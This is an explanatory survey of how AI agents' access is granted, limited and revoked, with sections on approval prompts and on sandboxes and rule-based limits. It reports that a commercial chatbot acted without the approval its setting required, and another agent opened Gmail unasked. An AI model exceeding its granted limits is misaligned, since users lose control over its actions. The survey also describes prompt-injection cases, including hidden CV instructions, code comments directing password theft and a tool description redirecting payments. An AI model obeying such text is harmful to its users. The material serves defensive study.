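# How AI agents' access to locations, tools and resources is granted, limited and withdrawn

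## What it means to give an agent access, and why access changes its autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, driverless taxis and delivery drones. What an agent can do on its own depends partly on its capability and partly on its access, meaning the places it may enter, the tools it may call, and the data, money and computing power it may use. Somebody has to grant this access, usually a user, an employer or a public authority, and they can attach conditions to it.

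Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person choosing or confirming each step. When a task requires access an agent doesn't have, either a person takes over or the work stops. For example, an agent that is allowed to write a software fix but not publish it has to hand the fix to a developer. Once the developer lets it publish, the agent no longer needs that handover, so it does more on its own even though its AI model hasn't changed.

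### Authority, permission, grant, approval

Computer security has had terms for describing access since the 1970s, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, adapts them to agents. *Authority* is the full set of resources that someone may use and effects that they may produce. A *permission* is one allowed operation, such as reading a given folder. In a *grant*, a user gives an agent part of their authority, under stated conditions and within their organisation's rules. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows one sensitive operation or expands the grant.

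Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test (a small program that checks whether a larger one behaves as it should) is failing. The developer's authority may cover the company's whole codebase and its live servers, but the grant covers only reading this project and running this test. Reading the project folder is one permission within that grant. If the agent then asks to download a missing component and the developer clicks "yes", the click is an approval.

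Most of these ideas are old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing, and used "grant" to mean "authorize". Separating approval from the grant matters more with agents because so much of an agent's work is determined after the grant. A permission at one boundary also does not carry over to the next. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone.

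### What an agent can do, can attempt and may do

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) separates three properties that people often treat as one. *Competence* is what the agent can infer or plan. *Affordance* is what its harness (the software around the model that supplies instructions, memory and tools) lets it attempt. *Authority* is what the surrounding system permits it to do on the user's behalf.

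An agent can have a tool without permission to use it, or permission to do something without a tool for doing it. For example, an agent may have a "deploy" command while the server rejects its credentials, so its attempts to deploy fail. Or its account may have the right to delete a database while none of its tools can issue the deletion. If someone later adds a general-purpose command line, the agent can use that right, even though nobody had thought about it.

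The most common mistake is probably to give an agent authority because it is good at a task. Zhang and Zhang argue that evidence of competence shows how well an agent is likely to use authority, but does not show that it will resist an attacker's instructions. They would therefore include in every grant an effect ceiling, a limit that nothing the agent does later can raise.

### From a failing test to a live service

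Zhang and Zhang's main example is a coding agent whose task moves from one phase to the next. The developer who asked for a diagnosis might then ask the agent to edit the code, push the change to the repository that the whole team shares, and finally deploy it to the servers that customers use.

| Step | Access the agent needs | New effects |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Read code and logs; run the test | The agent sees whatever the files contain, including any passwords left in them; the test itself executes code on the machine |
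| Edit | Write to a private working copy | Files change on one machine, where the developer can still discard the changes |
| Push | Send data to the shared repository | Colleagues receive the new code; automated jobs may start; information leaves the machine |
| Deploy | Use credentials for live servers | Customers depend on the new code; a fault can interrupt the service or damage live data |

Zhang and Zhang stress that an agent that moves from editing to pushing can make a remote change while the model, the harness and the list of available tools stay "bit-identical". A monitor that watched only for new tools would miss this. Their argument is formal, and they acknowledge that they have not measured how often this causes trouble in practice. But the argument requires only a task with a consequential late stage that the tool list does not distinguish from the earlier ones.

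Permissions also combine. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends data over a network may each look low-risk, but together they are enough to leak a secret. Zhang and Zhang show that once an agent is allowed to run arbitrary commands, nobody can calculate exactly what it could bring about by chaining its permissions. Doing so would also solve the halting problem (whether a given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve for every program. The sound approach is to overestimate what the agent can reach, although this blocks some legitimate work.

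### Tools, resources and places

Permission to use a tool usually covers repeated use, so an agent that may run a test can run it a hundred times. Resources such as money and computing power, however, are used up. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises the purchase of one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. To check a spending permission, a system therefore needs a record of what has already been spent as well as the rule. Reading data does not use it up, but an agent keeps what it learned after the permission ends.

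For machines that move, access mainly means where they may go. The nearest thing to a permission list for road vehicles is the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats the definition from the engineering body SAE International, which covers the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These include geography, weather, time of day and whether particular road features are present. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle designed for a geographically defined area, in daylight only, at no more than 25 miles an hour. This is much like a software grant that specifies the resource, the hours and the rate of use.

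A design domain, though, starts as an engineer's statement of where the vehicle works, so it describes competence. It becomes a limit on authority when someone holds the manufacturer to it. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* does this by requiring manufacturers, as a condition of a permit, to name the domain and certify that their vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it.

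The parallel also fails when access is refused. When a computer rejects an unauthorised request, nothing happens, and that is normally safe. But a car in moving traffic can leave its design domain without changing its route, for example when fog comes down, and doing nothing is then not an option. A limit on where the car may operate therefore has to include a way out. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle should detect that its conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by reaching what engineers call a minimum risk condition.

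### What the autonomy scales leave out

Whoever deploys an agent can vary its access and its supervision separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper gives the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised, which makes it highly autonomous despite its very limited access. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has much more access but less autonomy. Likewise, one developer could let the coding agent deploy code but insist on confirming every command, while another could leave it unsupervised overnight in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs it can reach.

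The two controls still affect each other. Feng and colleagues describe one research agent at five levels of autonomy. At the fourth level, it asks its user for help only when it is stuck, and it gets stuck largely because it lacks access, for example when it reaches a login screen or an analysis tool that needs a key. A user who had provided the passwords and keys at the start would have heard from it less often. Withholding access therefore creates some supervision, which the user loses by granting access, even if nobody intended either effect.

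Scales of autonomy mostly measure how closely a system is supervised. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading agents that companies build for themselves, traces this long tradition to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work.

The best-known descendant is SAE's scale for driving, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Its current text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), defines the levels by what the human user, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle each do. The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, and each feature has its own design domain where one applies. The standard's example of a Level 4 feature is one that drives, and handles its own failures, within a city centre marked off by a geofence (a boundary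 on a map). The feature would still be Level 4 if that area were a single street. The level determines where a system can drive only at Level 5, where the domain is unlimited, according to the specification *Road Vehicles*.

Feng and colleagues name their five levels of autonomy after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything, while an observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. They deliberately hold the model, tools and environment constant across the levels, so an agent's level does not reflect its access. An observer-level agent may be a calculator or may have access to a company's servers. ARC adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. A firm that went by level alone would rank an unwatched calculator above a deployment agent that asks before each command, though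 it is not obvious that the calculator is more worrying. Feng and colleagues do account for access in their proposed "autonomy certificates". A third party would certify the highest level at which an agent may run with a given set of tools in a given environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if, for example, the agent gained a tool that could manipulate a database.

Morris and colleagues published a scale in 2023 that ties autonomy to capability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, the scale puts AI as a consultant at Level 2, AI as a collaborator at Level 3 and fully autonomous AI at Level 5, and the higher levels become possible as general capability grows. The scale leaves out whether anyone has granted the agent access. Greater capability may make a level possible, but an agent does not operate at that level until someone gives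 it the access and stops checking each step. Feng and colleagues observe that a very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Nearly all current research on agents and access draws on two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. *Least privilege* means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer suspects when someone misuses a privilege. *Complete mediation* means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduced the page containing both principles for a university course on computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder offered them as lessons of experience, because nobody then had a complete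 method for building a large general-purpose system without security flaws.

For the coding agent, least privilege means that being asked for a diagnosis doesn't give it the right to push changes. Complete mediation is harder to achieve than it sounds. A check inside the agent's "push" tool does little if the agent can also contact the repository directly from a command line, so the check has to happen at the repository itself. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The same concern applies to an agent that works for hours on a single early approval.

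A system can nominally follow both principles and still fail if a program uses its legitimate authority for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this failure its name and described a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

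Hardy concluded that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and the staff who gave it its licence, and could not specify which one it was using. Checking file names would not have helped much, because users had good reasons to write in other directories and the list of sensitive files kept growing. He preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The compiler would write its debugging output with the user's capability and its statistics with its own, so it could not mix them up.

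Language models have brought back the confused deputy problem in a form that is harder to fix. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence that told it to ignore its directions, would follow the sentence instead. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", which now covers any text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C (2025) for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

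He also explains why language models lack the usual fix, which is to keep commands and data strictly apart, as a database can. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and has no built-in boundary between commands and data. He calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He advises planning for the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call, and relying on safeguards outside the model to limit what it can do.

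Access is therefore the main factor in how much harm an injection can do. Suppose a comment in downloaded code tells the coding agent to collect passwords and send them to a stranger. During diagnosis, in a sandbox with no network, a deceived agent can't send them anywhere. Once it can push code, it has a way to send them out, and once it can deploy, the attacker may be able to reach customers. David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is strict, because a coding agent would lose the right to push while it was reading bug reports from the public.

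### Why a self-chosen route is hard to authorise

A reviewer can, at least in principle, read an ordinary program's code and work out in advance which files it will open and which services it will contact. An agent instead receives a goal and chooses its steps as it works, based on its instructions and what it finds.

Least privilege becomes ambiguous as a result. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process them on the spot, or retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service, and suppose that both plans give a report the user would accept. Every permission in the second plan may be indispensable *to that plan*, and the task needs none of the extra ones. Anyone who trims permissions only after the agent has settled on a plan will miss this. In their notation, Π<sub>q</sub>(g) is the set of plans that reach goal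 g at quality q or better, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set that the user has granted. The agent should look for a plan that satisfies

π ∈ Π<sub>q</sub>(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

that is, a good enough plan whose needs fit inside the existing grant. If it finds none, it can ask for a specific extension, offer a reduced result or seek clarification. Even so, there may be no smallest plan to prefer. Zhang and Zhang note that one route may require reading a local secret and another may require calling a remote service, and neither set of permissions contains the other. Somebody has to judge which exposure is worse.

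The agent also has to explore before it knows what access it needs. The cause of a failing test may lie in the file under test, in a settings folder the developer forgot to mention, or in another team's code. If access is narrow enough to be safe, the agent may be unable to find the fault. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first and treating any expansion as a separate request.

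An agent may use what it finds to make choices, but what it finds should not widen its permissions. In their example, the user has allowed the agent to send a report to the partner contact. A trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice, and a retrieved document includes a request to copy in Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task. The agent can use the directory entry to settle who the contact is, because the user left that open. Sending the report to Bob would need a further permission, which the document's writer has no authority to give. An ordinary program seldom has to make this distinction, because its author decided beforehand what each input could affect.

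A good result does not show that the agent stayed within its limits. A test may pass because the agent repaired the fault, or because it used a credential it was not supposed to use and changed something else. Zhang and Zhang describe the trade-off users face when they set limits in advance. A broad grant for the whole session lets the agent work without interruption, but gives it more access than most steps require. If the grant is narrow, the agent has to stop or repeatedly ask for permission once the task requires more access.

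## The case for asking a person before each consequential action

Some people think an agent should have little standing access, do harmless work freely, and stop for a person's approval before each consequential action. They consider the interruptions worthwhile.

One reason to ask is that the user knows things no general rule contains. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a product whose agent may send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule blocks a customer who wants to book through a specialist travel service, and it fails to protect one who never wants to share those details with anyone. The company can't tell in advance what each customer wants, but either could answer a question in seconds.

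Asking also protects against mistakes that nobody can undo. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, point out that an agent connected to a bank account so that it can shop easily "would be in a position to drain the bank account". A rough calculation shows when a question is worth the trouble. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, d the chance that the person notices and refuses, L the loss if it goes ahead, and c the cost of the interruption. Asking pays when

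p × d × L > c.

Suppose that one in a thousand of an agent's code pushes would expose customer data, that a developer asked to approve each push would catch half of those, and that each exposure would cost the company $100,000. Asking before every push is then worth up to $50 each time, far more than a minute of the developer's attention. When the agent is editing a private copy, the potential loss is close to zero and asking wastes the developer's time. The share of harmful pushes the developer would catch is uncertain, and it probably falls as requests multiply, since people who get too many tend to approve them without reading.

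Asking first also makes a person responsible for the action. If a developer approves a deployment, colleagues know who made the decision and whom to ask about it. Microsoft adopted six ethical principles for AI in 2018 and treated accountability as the foundation of the others. Under that principle, machines should "remain subject to effective oversight by people", and the people who design and operate them should stay answerable to everyone else. An approval serves this purpose only if the approver could judge the action; otherwise, they take the blame for something they hardly controlled.

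### Mitchell and colleagues, and Microsoft's draft code

Mitchell and her three co-authors, all at the AI company Hugging Face, write that "the more autonomous the system, the more we cede human control". They sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model decides. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between branches of a program. At the third, it chooses which tool to call and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it decides whether to carry on with another step. At the fifth, it creates and runs new code.

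Mitchell and colleagues object to the top level of autonomy, at which an agent can write its own code, mainly because developers cannot foresee everything the agent might do. At lower levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, block all communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a route that nobody thought to block. An agent that works through the same screens as its user can also delete files or pay with a stored credit card without setting off any warning, because its actions look like the user's. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents, but many foreseeable harms", and prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control and can say "no".

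The paper bases this conclusion on a reading of product marketing, case studies, news and earlier research, and a judgement of how 14 values fare as autonomy rises. It does not count incidents or measure harm. It marks five of the values, including efficiency and assistance to users, as bringing both opportunities and risks at higher levels of autonomy, so "no clear benefit" is a judgement about the balance. It acknowledges that some researchers want full autonomy, either to understand human intelligence better or because they expect very general AI to help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but argues that people should keep some control even over AI of that kind.

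The argument less clearly supports asking a person before each action. Under the paper's table of levels, the coding agent from the failing-test example is fully autonomous because it writes and runs code, even if the developer confirms every command. The paper's text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent in a well-built sandbox would not qualify. Under this definition, the paper supports keeping constraints and a working override, and approval is one of several ways to do that.

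In the historical example, from 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example has a similar gap, because those people had independent evidence to check, while a developer answering a yes-or-no prompt often has little besides the agent's own description of the action.

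Microsoft has taken a similar position. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs its AI division, wrote that he wanted AI "within limits" rather than "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". On 14 September 2026 the company published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a set of rules for its in-house models. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's overriding objective is that humans must retain meaningful control over AI.

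The rules in Microsoft's code most relevant to access concern scope. According to IT-Online's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026), models must work strictly within the bounds operators request and must not expand their own goals. Any sub-agent a model delegates work to must have limits at least as strict and must obey shutdown instructions. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) adds that models would have to treat any violation of the code as a failure, which is meant to stop them from going to dangerous lengths to finish a task.

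Under rules like these, a coding agent that has permission only to diagnose a fault can't decide for itself to push a fix. It has to ask or stop. How often it should ask while acting within its permission depends on how broad the operator has made that permission. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft when it opened a six-week consultation. Woollacott reports that the company planned a revised version for late 2026, to guide model development from 2027. A rule of conduct that a model learns in training is also different from software that holds an action until somebody approves it.

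### How a permission request works

An agent acts by proposing a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and inputs. In a typical design, the harness intercepts the call and compares it with its stored rules. The harness runs the call if a rule allows it and refuses if a rule forbids it. If no rule applies, the harness pauses the agent and asks the user, who usually gets a short list of answers modelled on the permission boxes on mobile phones.

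If the user answers "once", the call runs and no rule is stored, so the user is asked again next time. "Always" runs the call and stores a rule that allows later calls like it, while "never" stores a rule that forbids them. Michael and Roesner describe two research systems, IsolateGPT and GAAP, that work in roughly this way. Both treat the user's decisions as updates to the policy and apply them mechanically to later requests. A third system, Prudentia, asks the user on every query whether to override its default policy.

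The phrase "calls like it" is ambiguous. If a person answers "always" to one push, the harness could store permission to push to this branch until tonight, or permission to push anything anywhere permanently. For the failing test, an agent with very little standing access might make the following requests.

| Request | What "once" allows | What a broad "always" would store | What the developer needs to know |
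|---|---|---|---|
| Run the failing test | One run | Every later run, including after the agent has rewritten the test | Whether the test touches anything outside the machine |
| Read a settings folder outside the project | Reading what is there now | Reading whatever colleagues put there later | Whether the folder contains passwords |
| Download a missing component | One version of one component | Later downloads, perhaps from other publishers | Whether the publisher is trustworthy |
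| Push the fix to the shared repository | One set of changes | Later changes that nobody has looked at | Whether the changes include a secret, and which automated jobs will start |
| Deploy to live servers | One release | Every later release | Whether this is a bad moment, and whether the team can reverse the release |

The last column shows where the argument from context applies. The developer is the right person to ask about deployment because they know, for example, that the sales team has a demonstration at three o'clock. But they may know no more than the agent does about who publishes an obscure component, so their answer to a request about one adds little safety.

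Products also differ in what triggers a request. Some prompt the user for every action of a given type, so the user's answer is itself the check. Others use software to detect policy violations and prompt the user only when it finds one. Michael and Roesner distinguish between these designs, which matters because the second never alerts the user to violations that the software misses.

### What researchers propose and what companies sell

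Michael and Roesner, both at the University of Washington, studied how much say users have over what their agents may do. Between April and early June 2026, they found 30 candidates by starting with influential or recent papers on agent security and following citations. They dropped nine that dealt with language models on their own, set one policy for all users, or described no concrete system. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed publications, 12 preprints and one open-source project without a paper. Two of the preprints are versions of the same work.

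The systems were classified by how they handle three stages of applying a user's policy. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent not to touch the live servers. *Specifying* is how the user expresses the policy, here in a sentence. *Deriving* is how the system turns that sentence into an internal rule, such as a ban on the "deploy" command. *Enforcing* is how the system catches violations while the agent runs. The developer's intent can be lost at any stage. For instance, the derived rule might cover the "deploy" command but miss a script that does the same thing.

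At the first stage, six of the systems accept plain language and five offer fixed choices of the always-or-never kind, while another five give users no way of stating a policy at all. Only one lets users write any policy they like, up to full programs. At the second, nine systems can use the user's policy exactly as given, while seven have an AI model predict a policy from the task or its context. At the third, 12 rely at least partly on ordinary code to enforce the rules without a person. Only three ask the user to judge actions as they come up. (Some systems fall into more than one category.)

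The researchers then tested five commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's ChatGPT in chat mode, ChatGPT in agent mode, which controls a browser, and the desktop agent Codex. They set up clean accounts, granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a local folder, and gave each agent tasks under every available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permissions and checked whether the agents had actually lost access.

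They found that these products tend towards one of two extremes. At one, the user has to decide constantly, as in ChatGPT's chat mode, which required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission setting. The researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. At the other, a language model reviews actions on the user's behalf, and the user may have little idea when it is doing so (a later section covers how well such reviewers perform). Codex did have a visible switch for this, off by default, but it applied to all tools in a session at once.

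Claude's chatbot is the clearest example of hidden review. Users could set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the action needed no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. No setting guaranteed that Claude would ask every time, so a user who wanted to prevent unapproved actions had to block the tool.

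ChatGPT could ask for approval too often in chat mode. Its agent mode, however, had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail there without asking for the approval that chat mode would have required.

These tests can establish only so much, because the researchers observed closed products from outside, tested a small number of permissions, and such products change quickly. The Claude result is still hard to dismiss as a fluke, because they repeated it in fresh sessions. It matters to the case for asking because a person can't take responsibility for a decision that a model made without telling them.

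### Ways of asking less often

A developer can cut the number of requests by approving a whole plan. The agent lists its intended steps, and the developer reads them together and agrees once. Reading them together can also expose a dangerous combination of steps that would look harmless if the requests arrived an hour apart. But the agent often can't write an accurate plan until it has explored. If it comes back whenever the plan changes, the developer avoids far fewer requests, and if it doesn't, the approval has to be vague enough to cover surprises. The developer also has to approve a step like "push the fix" before the fix exists.

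Another possibility is to ask only about irreversible acts, which fits the inequality above because those acts usually have the largest losses. Somebody then has to list them in advance, but whether an act is reversible depends on circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup. Pushing code can be irreversible if the agent included a password by mistake, because colleagues may copy it before the developer restores the earlier code. Even reading a file can be irreversible if the agent sends the contents to its provider's servers, because nobody can undo the disclosure. Under this design, the user also hears nothing about a long run of small, reversible errors that will take days to sort out.

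Predicting what a user would allow removes the most permission questions. Five systems in Michael and Roesner's survey infer a policy from the task, the agent's current state or similar context, without asking the user for one. Another, by Wu and colleagues, extrapolates from a limited set of the user's earlier choices. Prediction probably works well for routine decisions. It is weakest on exceptions, such as when a user who normally shares a calendar doesn't want to, and exceptions are much of the reason for asking a person.

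Users therefore need a way to correct both stored answers and predictions, but Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 research systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it. Two of those six allow changes only between sessions, which is little help during one long task. Two other systems update their policies from the user's choices to allow or deny an action but offer no way to prevent or reverse the update, so a hurried "yes" can affect decisions long after the user has forgotten giving it.

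Commercial agents mostly do better on this point, though Claude Cowork is a partial exception. New Cowork sessions started without the old permissions, but when the researchers reopened an earlier session, it still had access to a folder. As far as they could tell, a user could permanently remove that access only by uninstalling the app or through the operating system, if the system allowed it.

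## The case for fixed limits enforced by software

Approval depends on a person paying attention at the right moment. Some researchers would rather set an agent's limits before it starts, enforce them with ordinary software that the agent can't change, and let it act freely within them.

The best argument for fixed limits enforced by software is that they hold however the model behaves. A language model may make different choices each time it does the same task, and an attacker's text can redirect it. A short program that checks each request against a list of permissions gives the same answer to the same request, whatever led the agent to make it. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, writes that a credential absent from an agent's context "cannot be misused regardless of the agent's reasoning or evasion sophistication". The owner doesn't have to predict what a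 more capable model might try, because an agent with no route to the customer database, for example, can't delete it.

Firm limits also make it reasonable to give an agent more freedom. A developer can leave a coding agent running overnight, knowing that the worst it can do is ruin a private copy of the code. Software can check thousands of actions that nobody would have time to read.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes fixed checks on tool calls as rigorous guarantees that are limited in scope. A check covers only the requests that pass through it, and only the features it examines. Suppose again that a comment in downloaded code tells the coding agent to send the company's passwords to a stranger. Four kinds of limit could prevent this, but each has a gap.

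| Kind of limit | How it could stop the theft | How the theft could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The password file is outside the sandbox, and the agent can't contact the stranger's address | Someone left a password in the project folder, and the agent may publish that folder |
| Rules on tool calls | The email tool accepts only the developer's address as a recipient | Another tool can also send data, and its rule is looser |
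| Permissions over resources | The agent may read source code but not settings, whichever tool it uses | Someone classed the password file as source code |
| Information-flow control | The agent may use the passwords, but software blocks anything derived from them from leaving | Nobody labelled the passwords as secret |

### Sandboxes, and AgentBound for tool servers

Normally, a program can open any file that its user can open, start other programs and contact any address on the internet. A sandbox limits it to the folders, programs and addresses that somebody has selected, and the operating system enforces those limits.

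An agent's tools need confining too. Many agents get tools from separate programs called tool servers, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) points out that these servers commonly run on the user's machine with all the user's privileges. In one published example, a server that appeared to look up places on Google Maps contained code that switched its requests to a different address.

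Their system, AgentBound, confines a server in four steps:

1. The server's developer supplies a manifest, which lists the general capabilities the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The researchers modelled the list of possible capabilities on Android's app permissions.
2. The user makes each capability specific, for example by naming one folder to read and one website to contact.
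3. AgentBound starts the server in a container, a lightweight sandbox that gives it no privileges beyond those.
4. Once the server's software is installed, a firewall allows the approved addresses and blocks all others.

Critics often object that fixed limits are laborious to configure. To reduce the work, the researchers had an AI agent draft manifests from the source code of 296 popular servers, and they sent 96 of the drafts to the servers' developers. Seventeen developers accepted the draft, four rejected it, and nearly all the others never replied. The paper's accuracy figure of 80.9% counts only the acceptances and rejections. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, at about 20 minutes each, and the AI drafts agreed with theirs on 96.5% of the capabilities. Most of the disagreements were capabilities missing from the draft, which would block part of a server's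 work without exposing anything.

One test of AgentBound's sandbox used a server built to steal a private login key. Without AgentBound, the server read the key and sent it out. With its network access blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with its file access restricted, it couldn't read the key. A second test used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks from eight, partly stopped a ninth that combined several attacks, and failed to stop the other five.

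One of those five was a server that told the time. Its tool description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments whenever the agent used a separate payment tool. The payment tool was allowed to make payments, so the sandbox had nothing to block. A sandbox limits which resources a program can reach, but it can't distinguish a payment the user wants from one an attacker wants.

AgentBound adds a fraction of a second when a server starts and less than a millisecond to each operation after that. Bühler and colleagues did not test whether agents completed fewer tasks under it. The guarantee also depends on the container software and the operating system beneath it. A flaw in either could let a server escape its container, so Bühler and colleagues suggest adding layers of protection.

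### Rules on individual tool calls

A sandbox that allows email usually allows any email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected instruction can then send secrets out in a plausible-looking message. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call more closely, with rules that cover the tool's name and its inputs. For example, a rule can allow chat messages to one recipient or payments below a certain amount. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

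In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first set of rules allows the agent only to search for that email. Completing the list requires summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so a language model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read 20 emails and post on Slack. These rules expand what the agent may do, so they need approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting messages to that name, and Progent applies this change at once because it only removes permissions. One of the 20 emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so its attempt to forward the inbox fails. The agent receives an error message and finishes the summary.

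Progent doesn't rely on the language model to say whether a change is an expansion. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that rules P allow. A proposed set of rules P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver (a program that decides whether logical statements can be true) checks each proposed rule change by looking for any call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If it finds one, the change needs approval. Hostile text may lead the model to propose dangerous rules, but it can't make the solver classify them as harmless. Without approval, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same.

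AgentDojo is a benchmark of banking, chat, travel and office tasks in which the data contains hostile instructions. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

These results are weaker evidence for fixed limits than they seem. To imitate a careless user, the researchers had the system approve every expansion automatically, so the guarantee against unapproved expansion had no effect on the results. The improvement came from rules that a language model wrote and could loosen. In a test closer to a fixed limit, the initial rules stayed in force throughout, and 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Agents did somewhat better at their tasks when the rules could expand. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every proposed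 expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

Most of these tests also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was easy to deceive. Without any protection, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%. The absolute benefit is smaller with a better model, but Progent still stopped more than 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded.

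Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, because the user had asked it to book a hotel. Progent also does nothing about misleading text in the agent's answers.

Rules written by people are not always better. On ASB, hand-written rules cut successful attacks to zero, but the researchers who wrote them knew which tools to distrust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

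The timing of the limit also matters. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on the agent's authority for the whole task before the agent reads any repository text or tool output. An injected instruction then arrives too late to influence the ceiling, and helper agents can receive only authority within it. The ceiling can't allow for what the agent discovers later, so the agent still has to stop or ask when it encounters unforeseen work.

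### Calculating the smallest set of permissions

If people find rules hard to write and language models write them imperfectly, software could calculate an agent's permissions instead. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this using the groups of operations that services such as Gmail already publish. The agent submits a plan, MiniScope works out the minimum permissions it needs, and the user approves any that are new. Software then checks every call against the permissions the user has granted.

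Suppose the agent plans to find a message, read it and send a reply, and the mail service offers four permissions. Each permission is scored by the number of operations it allows, the measure Zhu and colleagues use, and a lower score is better. The figures are invented.

| Permission | Find | Read | Send | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search mail | Yes | No | No | 6 |
| 2. Read mail | Yes | Yes | No | 9 |
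| 3. Send mail | No | No | Yes | 4 |
| 4. Full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30 |

Let x<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the user grants permission i and 0 if not. The problem is to minimise

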